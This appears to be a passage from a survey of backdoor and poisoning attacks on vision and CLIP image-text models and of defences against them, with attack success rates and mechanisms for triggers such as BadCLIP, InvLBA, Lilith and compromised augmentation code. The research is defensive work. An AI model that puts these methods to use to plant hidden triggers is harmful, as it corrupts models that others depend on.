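Self-supervised learning methods such as SimCLR use no labels. An attacker who pastes a patch only onto pictures of rottweilers can make the network associate the patch with rottweilers. A simple classifier later trained on the network's features will label other patched images "rottweiler", even if the classifier's own training data are clean.

*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* tested this attack on ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes. The poisoning rates were 0.5% and 1.0%, meaning that half or all of the target class had the patch. Across ten target classes, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time at the lower rate and 50.4% at the higher one.

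The paper's defence, PoisonCAM, looks for the patch by covering parts of each image. It first sorts the images into 1,000 clusters by their features. It then covers a random square of 60 by 60 pixels, records whether the image moves to another cluster, and repeats this with 256 squares. A square that changes the cluster scores 1. Any other square scores between 0 and 1, depending on how far the image ends up from the centre of its cluster. The attention map gives each pixel the average score of the squares that covered it:

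A = (m₁·a₁ + m₂·a₂ + … + m_B·a_B)/(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_B)

Here m_j is 1 for pixels under square j and 0 elsewhere, a_j is the square's score, and B is 256. Unlike AttentionMix's map, this map shows which regions change the outcome when covered, so it is a more direct test for a trigger.

PoisonCAM takes the region with the highest total as the candidate trigger, pastes it onto 1,000 other images and counts how many change cluster. A real trigger should move many of them. PoisonCAM then trains a detector on the 20 highest-scoring candidates, removes every image the detector flags and trains a new network on the rest.

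An earlier defence, PatchSearch, follows similar steps but finds candidates with Grad-CAM, a heat map calculated from the network's gradients. In a test with rottweilers as the target, 3% of its top 100 candidates contained the real patch, compared with 96% for PoisonCAM. At the 0.5% poisoning rate, PatchSearch removed about 12,800 images on average, a tenth of the data, and still missed 15.6% of the poisoned ones. PoisonCAM removed about 1,570 and missed 1.3%. Average attack success fell to 4.8% with PatchSearch and 0.7% with PoisonCAM. At the 1.0% rate, attack success was 2.0% with PatchSearch and 1.1% with PoisonCAM.

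The paper also tested i-CutMix, a version of CutMix for unlabelled data. It treats each image as its own class, so the mixed label gives each image's share of the mixture. With rottweilers as the target, the undefended attack succeeded 63.9% of the time at the 0.5% rate and 70.9% at the 1.0% rate. i-CutMix alone reduced this to a level the paper calls "sufficiently low" and gave better accuracy than PatchSearch. Adding i-CutMix to either removal method improved that method's results, and PoisonCAM with i-CutMix had the highest accuracy at both rates.

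For rottweilers, though, both removal methods had already reduced attack success to 0.6% or less, so i-CutMix could improve little except accuracy. Laptops would have been a harder test, because that attack still succeeded 24.5% of the time after PatchSearch at the lower poisoning rate. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), which introduced PatchSearch, found the opposite ranking, with PatchSearch working better than i-CutMix, but also found that the two worked best together.

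All these tests used a visible patch. PoisonCAM would probably work poorly against a whole-image trigger such as Freq, because covering one square would leave most of the pattern in place.

### Image-text models

CLIP, the model that Xu and colleagues used to check labels, has one network for images and another for text. Training brings each image's features close to those of its caption. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana". An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training images and giving them captions about bananas.

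Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) found in *CleanCLIP* that 75 poisoned image-caption pairs among three million were enough for an attack success rate of 95.26%. Their defence fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean pairs. The model learns to match images to captions, and also to match each image to a heavily altered copy of itself and each caption to a copy with some words changed. This is meant to make the image features depend on the picture and not on the captions that were paired with the trigger.

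With 100,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP cut the success rate of BadNets from 99.94% to 10.46%, Blend from 99.45% to 9.8%, WaNet from 99.17% to 0.1% and the label-consistent attack from 83.58% to 11.08%. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. Fine-tuning on the same pairs without the altered copies left the success rates of the first three attacks at 98% or more. Training only on the altered copies removed all four backdoors but reduced accuracy from about 19% to between 11% and 13%, because the model began to lose the learned association between images and captions.

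Visible triggers were harder to remove than hidden ones. With only 10,000 clean pairs, BadNets still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 5.9% for Blend and 0.16% for WaNet. Defenders with clean labelled images can use a simpler method, which is to fine-tune the image network on them. When Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 images, no attack succeeded more than 0.17% of the time.

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces RoCLIP, which defends a model while it trains on poisoned data. RoCLIP alters all images and captions. Every third epoch, it also matches each image with the most similar caption in a large random pool instead of its own. If a patched photograph of a dog has a caption about bananas, it will probably be matched with a caption about dogs.

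In the main experiment, RoCLIP reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 78% to 0%. In a smaller experiment, augmentation alone reduced the rate from 42.3% to 0.33%, or one of the 300 test images. The caption pool was therefore hardly needed against this backdoor. It was more useful against a different attack, which uses no trigger and makes the model misclassify chosen images.

Bansal and colleagues had found that augmentation during training on poisoned data failed against three of four attacks, which still succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. The two groups' results may differ because they used the altered images differently. In CleanCLIP, the model compares altered images with the originals but still matches each original poisoned image to its false caption. In RoCLIP, the altered images appear to replace the originals in that matching, so the intact trigger appears with the false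 caption less often. Yang and colleagues also trained on far fewer images and for fewer epochs.

### Triggers that survive augmentation

CleanCLIP works less well against BadCLIP, an attack designed for image-text models. With ordinary triggers, poisoned images form a group whose features are unlike those of any real object, and CleanCLIP breaks up that group. BadCLIP adjusts its patch until triggered images have much the same features as images of real bananas, the target class, so there is no separate group to break up.

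In *CleanerCLIP*, Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024) respond by altering the meaning of captions. From "a black dog chases a ball", the method might produce a shorter true caption, "dog chases ball", and a false one, "dog eats ball". The model learns to place the image near the true caption and away from the false one. This reduced BadCLIP's success rate to 17.85%, compared with 69.87% for CleanCLIP and 99.27% for no defence. SIG's success rate was 1.41%, down from 10.06% with CleanCLIP, but Blend's hardly changed, at 12.84%. For BadCLIP, Xun and colleagues altered 3,000 captions per epoch instead of the usual 1,000, although a defender would not know which attack to expect. They have not tested the method against triggers hidden in text.

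Much simpler triggers are also a problem. Earlier tests had used random noise for the BadNets patch and the Blend overlay. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) replaced the noise with coloured stripes one pixel wide, faint triangles or the word "Watermarked". The table gives attack success rates for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network, including results for the paper's own defence, PAR. A dash means no test was run.

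| Trigger | No defence | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 75.1% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 82.0% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise overlay | 99.4% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% | 7.0% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7% | 37.1% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Text watermark | 95.6% | 59.1% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
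| BadCLIP | 98.8% | – | 40.1% | 30.4% |

A trigger's visibility does not predict how well augmentation works here. WaNet, the least visible of the older triggers, was the easiest to remove, but the striped overlay, which is also faint at 3% of full strength, survived CleanCLIP more than half the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoCLIP, which was designed for training a new model and which Singh and colleagues had to adapt to repair an existing one.

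They suspect that CleanCLIP removes noise well because its alterations produce something similar. When they added stripes to those alterations, the striped overlay's success rate fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, but the text watermark's fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier conclusion that augmentation helps only when it resembles the trigger.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the altered copies remove the backdoor at all. Against the striped patch, giving those copies up to 1,000 times their normal weight barely changed the attack success rate. Larger updates to the model's weights lowered it from 62.3% to 16.8% and reduced accuracy by about three points. They infer that CleanCLIP works by moving the model away from its poisoned state. But Bansal and colleagues found that giving the altered copies more weight steadily weakened a Blend attack, so the inference may hold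 only for triggers that the alterations do not resemble.

PAR encourages that movement directly by rewarding the model, up to a limit, for producing features different from those of the poisoned model. Training on clean pairs keeps the model accurate. Its only augmentations are light noise and very small Cutout squares. PAR beat or tied with CleanCLIP against every trigger in the table, with similar accuracy, but attacks using the striped patch still succeeded 42.4% of the time.

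Tuning also affects these comparisons. On the same BadCLIP model, CleanCLIP left an attack success rate of 89.6% with the settings used by BadCLIP's inventors and 40.1% with those used by Singh and colleagues, at almost equal accuracy. That difference is nearly as large as CleanerCLIP's reported advantage over CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues did not test CleanerCLIP because its code was not available, so its performance against stripes and watermarks is unknown.

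A more recent approach fits the augmentation to the trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines a CLIP model adapted to a new task by prompt tuning, which trains a small set of added inputs and leaves the main model unchanged. For each class, it searches for a small change to images that makes the model choose that class, and treats the class with the most abnormal result as the likely target. The defender then adds the change it found for that class to clean images and fine-tunes the model on them with their correct labels, which reduced attack success to below 10%. The defender needs full access to the model and some clean labelled images, but does not have to guess whether the trigger is noise, stripes or text.

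## Attacks that anticipate augmentation

Most attacks tested so far were not designed to defeat augmentation. Researchers call an attack adaptive when the attacker designs it around an expected defence. Only a few studies have tested augmentation against adaptive attacks, and none appears to have tested AttentionMix this way.

### A trigger that survives crops and flips

Turner and colleagues planned for augmentation in designing their 2019 label-consistent attack. Crops and flips can damage the one-corner pattern in their first version, so they changed its placement to keep it visible after either.

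Turner and colleagues compared the two versions of their attack with "frog" as the target label. Without augmentation, both worked about equally well. With random flips and two-pixel crops, the one-corner version hardly worked, while the changed version succeeded more often than it had without augmentation. They suggest that augmented images are harder to classify, which pushes the network to rely on the trigger. This is plausible because their attack already perturbs images for the same reason before adding the pattern, but they did not test the explanation separately.

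The changed placement also worked with a much fainter pattern. In networks trained with crops and flips, 300 poisoned images were enough. When the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, showing it at full strength at test time raised its success rate to nearly 100%.

Crops and flips do not reliably stop the simpler placement either. Zhu and colleagues trained with both, and their version of the attack, which used a single BadNets square, still succeeded at least 94% of the time. They may have used more poisoned images or a stronger perturbation.

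### Mixing when the attacker knows about it

Borgnia and colleagues ran adaptive tests of stronger augmentations against targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor attack. As in their tests with noise, they used gradient matching, which targets a single chosen image. The attacker could change each pixel of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images by at most 16 brightness steps out of 255. The attacker works out these changes using a stand-in for the victim's network, and in the adaptive tests this stand-in was trained with the same augmentation as the victim's network.

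The tests included MaxUp, which makes several altered copies of each image and trains only on the one the network handles worst. If x̃₁ to x̃_m are the copies and L is the training loss, the loss for that image is:

max{L(x̃₁), L(x̃₂), …, L(x̃_m)}

Here MaxUp made four copies of each image, with a different Cutout square in each. The table gives the attack's success rates and the accuracy on clean images from the 2020 paper.

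| Augmentation | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| mixup | 45% | 72.73% | 91.50% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| MaxUp with Cutout | 5.26% | 20% | 86.05% |

Four-way mixup looked as good as MaxUp when the attacker didn't know about the augmentation, but it failed more than half the time when the attacker did. MaxUp resisted these informed attacks best, though it lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. Borgnia and colleagues think it works by smoothing the boundaries between classes, which makes it harder for an attack to bend a boundary around a single image.

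CutMix was the only augmentation that worked better against an attacker who knew about it than against one who didn't. Borgnia and colleagues explain why CutMix did better than mixup against the aware attacker. A mixup image contains the attacker's entire pattern of changes, only fainter, so the attacker can plan for that. With CutMix, the attacker cannot know in advance where the box will fall. This explains why knowing about CutMix might not help the attacker much, but not why that knowledge would make the attack weaker.

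The drop may be due to chance. Borgnia and colleagues describe each figure as an average over 20 runs, and each run either succeeds or fails at getting one picture misclassified. CutMix's figures then correspond to 15 and 12 successes, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The number of runs also seems to have varied, since 72.73% is eight out of 11 or 16 out of 22, and 5.26% is one out of 19. Only four-way mixup shows a change too large to dismiss. It went from one success in 20 runs to 11 in 20, which would happen by chance about once in 800 such comparisons.

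An attacker who knew about the defence also did better against DP-SGD, which adds noise to weight updates during training, so mixing is not unusually fragile. At the stronger of two noise settings, which had already reduced accuracy to 81.62%, the attack's success rate rose from 1% to 40%.

Some targeted attacks resist image mixing even when the attacker has not prepared for it. Mixup and CutMix each lowered the success rate of Poison Frogs from 80% to 5%. Against Convex Polytope, mixup lowered it from 95% to only 70%, and CutMix to 50%. Borgnia and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that Poison Frogs alters each image independently, while Convex Polytope arranges a group of poisoned images so that their features surround those of the target image.

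These results carry over only partly to backdoors. The hidden-trigger and label-consistent attacks also compute pixel changes on a stand-in network, so an attacker could adapt them in much the same way. A fixed BadNets patch involves no such computation. Borgnia and colleagues tested mixup and CutMix only against backdoor attackers unaware of the augmentation, so adapted versions of the two attacks that use a stand-in could succeed more often than the low rates measured in those tests.

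### No adaptive test of AttentionMix

No published study appears to test AttentionMix against an attacker who expects it. Zhu and colleagues tested six attacks, all of which predate AttentionMix, and varied the poisoning rate but not what the attacker knew. Later tests of the Victim and Beneficiary method added newer attacks, but apparently none designed to defeat it.

Borgnia and colleagues' explanation for CutMix is less reassuring for AttentionMix, which chooses its region by attention rather than at random. An attacker could not know which images training will pair, but might estimate where a similar network's attention would fall. Attention maps change as the network trains, so it is unclear whether that estimate would be accurate enough to help.

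A trigger that survived the mixing would still have to get past the filter and label suppression, so the full method might resist an adaptive attacker better than AttentionMix alone. But Zhao and Wressnegger found two existing attacks that defeated the full method without being tailored to it. The fall in four-way mixup's protection also suggests that near-perfect results against older attacks may not carry over to other attacks.

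### Training images from a generator

Defenders and developers can also enlarge a training set with an image generator that makes new pictures based on existing ones. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects clean-label attacks on six small data sets, three of which had only 100 original images per class. They added four generated images for each original.

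The attacker poisoned 20% of the target class. In the tests with generated images, the older attacks added their triggers after the generator had finished, so the experiment does not show whether passing a poisoned photograph through a generator would remove its trigger.

The table gives average success rates over the six data sets. Like the hidden-trigger attack, Sleeper Agent keeps its trigger out of the training images. COMBAT trains a second network to produce triggers. Xiang and colleagues designed the InvLBA attack for generated images.

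| Attack | Original images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets with correct labels | 5.96% | 7.21% |
| Label-consistent | 2.43% | 1.81% |
| Refool | 6.04% | 3.84% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4.21% | 2.42% |
| Narcissus | 25.31% | 18.35% |
| COMBAT | 22.70% | 7.86% |
| InvLBA | – | 71.74% |

Five of the six older attacks were weaker with generated images, but three of those five had barely worked without them. The label-consistent attack succeeded on 8.18% of triggered images in the small version of CIFAR-10, compared with about 95% in the tests by Zhu and colleagues on the full data set. Xiang and colleagues had tuned every attack to be invisible and used far fewer images, which probably explains much of the gap. Only Narcissus and COMBAT had high success rates without generated images, and on a data set of faces Narcissus was no weaker with them (73.20% without and 75.20% with).

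Xiang and colleagues explain the decline with a measure they call adversarial perturbation sensitivity. They add the trigger to images of the target class and record how much probability a clean network still gives that class. If the probability is high, a network has little need to learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues had tried to solve this problem with their perturbations.

Their measurements support this explanation only partly. On ten ImageNet classes, the value rose from 0.33 for original images to 0.45 for generated ones, as the theory predicts. On a data set of pets, it hardly changed, from 0.29 to 0.30, yet the success rate of Narcissus fell from 32.44% to 11.15% and that of COMBAT from 18.08% to 4.40%. InvLBA's value on the ImageNet classes was 0.38, which is worse for the attacker than the value for the older attacks on original images, but InvLBA succeeded far more often than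 any of them.

InvLBA changes the generator's internal representation of an image partway through generation, so the remaining steps work the trigger into the finished image. Its success rate ranged from 39.91% on a dataset of 196 car models to 98.27% on the small version of CIFAR-10. Twenty people who had learned what triggers tend to look like tried to pick the one poisoned image out of five and were wrong 80.2% of the time, about what guessing would give.

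Cleaning the training images with a diffusion model reduced InvLBA's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points on three data sets, but the rate stayed above 50% on each. Xiang and colleagues did not test mixup, CutMix or any other mixing method against InvLBA. Most of this research assumes an attacker who can only tamper with data before augmentation begins. InvLBA needs a more powerful attacker, who controls either how the generator makes images or the generated images that a supplier provides.

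### The augmentation code itself

Augmentation code can change any training image, and sometimes its label, after the defender has inspected the data. Developers often take this code from public libraries without reading it. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a compromised library can plant a backdoor even when the stored training set is clean.

They built three kinds of compromised augmentation. The first uses an ordinary alteration, such as a rotation, as the trigger and changes the labels of some rotated images. The second uses an image generator that sometimes adds a trigger. The third is a version of AugMix, which normally applies random combinations of simple alterations and blends the results. The compromised version chooses the combinations so that training on clean images changes the network much as training on poisoned ones would.

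| Compromised augmentation | Data set | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 45 degrees | CIFAR-10 | 94.43% | 94.66% | 100% |
| Image generator | Handwritten digits | 99.25% | 83.30% | 99.65% |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | 83.83% | 79.10% | 95.77% |

The rotation attack is the most practical of the three, since it does not reduce accuracy. The generator attack reduced accuracy much more, from 84.14% to between 26% and 53% on a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, which a developer would probably notice. The AugMix attack needed only ten altered batches after ten epochs of normal training, but choosing the combinations takes noticeable extra time.

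Each attack leaves different evidence. A developer who inspects the augmented images can find wrong labels in the first attack and triggers in the second. The second attack would not show up in the generator's code, because the backdoor is in the generator's learned weights. The AugMix attack produces images and labels that unmodified AugMix could have produced, so a developer can detect it only by reading the code. Rance and colleagues therefore advise developers to check both the source code and the output of any augmentation library.

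Rance and colleagues also used CutMix as a trigger. The backdoor succeeded on more than 99% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with no loss of accuracy. False labels are harder to spot in this attack because the augmentation library is supposed to mix labels when it applies CutMix.

More augmentation may not help. Rance and colleagues argue that later alterations would leave the malicious one in place, since a rotated picture is still rotated after a crop. Their attacks worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained with flips and small shifts, but they did not try mixing the images afterwards. Filtering the stored data would not help either, because the poisoned images do not exist until the augmentation code runs. The Victim and Beneficiary method would have the same weakness if its AttentionMix code were malicious, since it filters images before mixing them.

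### Triggers absent from the training data

Nearly every test of augmentation measures attack success with the trigger the attacker used in training. Two papers from 2026 found that other patterns can also activate a backdoor, so a low success rate for the original trigger may not mean the network is safe.

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) compared a network's internal features for clean images with those for the same images containing the trigger. They took the average difference as the direction in which the trigger shifts the features. For a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, shifting the features of clean images in this direction raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%.

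They then searched for small changes to each image that shifted its features in this direction and produced the target label. These changes looked nothing like the original trigger. The table shows how well the original and alternative triggers worked on CIFAR-10 after two repairs, Neural Attention Distillation and BAN. BAN fine-tunes the network on clean images while disturbing its neurons with the most damaging noise it can find.

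| Attack | Original trigger after attention distillation | Alternative triggers after attention distillation | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.92% | 63.38% | 11.73% | 80.88% |
| Blend | 7.86% | 79.11% | 9.44% | 87.48% |
| WaNet | 10.37% | 68.06% | 8.58% | 81.96% |
| Dynamic | 10.43% | 85.02% | 21.13% | 74.22% |

A clean network scores about 10% on this measure, which evidently includes images of the target class. By the usual test, the success rate of the original triggers, both repairs had therefore removed the backdoor in almost every case. Li and colleagues had used the same test to judge attention distillation.

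However, the alternative triggers may not use the backdoor at all, because small computed changes can push even an unpoisoned network towards almost any label. Abad and colleagues acknowledge this, so their search favours the backdoor's direction. But a search that ignored this direction also worked well. On the BadNets network before any repair, it produced the target label for 98.18% of CIFAR-10 images with changes of at most eight brightness steps out of 255. They do not report running either search on a clean network, so their results do not show how much of the remaining weakness comes from the poisoning.

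These alternative triggers are also less convenient for an attacker than a sticker, because the search for them needs access to the network and has to start again for every image. Abad and colleagues leave open whether one alternative trigger could work on many images or on several networks.

The second paper, *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026), has a better control. Its attack puts a single trigger in the training data and saves a family of related triggers for later use. The attacker uses a stand-in network to choose a family whose members differ as patterns but produce similar internal features.

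With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the original trigger succeeded 99.5% of the time and the unseen ones 97.1% on average. When Feng and colleagues instead drew variants at random from the same limited range of patterns, the average was 75.0%. Variants from outside that range succeeded only 10.1% of the time, which the researchers treat as chance. The network therefore responded to a family of related patterns rather than to just any small disturbance. Unseen triggers averaged at least 90% success in every combination of five data sets and five network designs.

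The unseen triggers also still worked after flips, added noise, compression, resizing, partial covering and changes in brightness. Feng and colleagues applied these alterations to test images, so the result provides little evidence about augmentation during training. Of the defences they tried, those that change a network's internal features or how it learns them weakened the whole family more than those that clean the input images, but often reduced accuracy more.

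Neither paper tested mixup, CutMix or AttentionMix. An augmentation that keeps a network from learning the backdoor might leave nothing for alternative triggers to activate, unlike a repair applied afterwards. That argument is weaker for the Victim and Beneficiary method, whose final stage had to remove an existing WaNet backdoor, much as attention distillation does. Zhu and colleagues measured the method's success only with the original trigger. Researchers could check whether any of the backdoor remained by searching for alternative triggers in the defended network and in a network of the same design trained on clean data. If the search succeeded much more often in the defended network, part of the backdoor would have survived.
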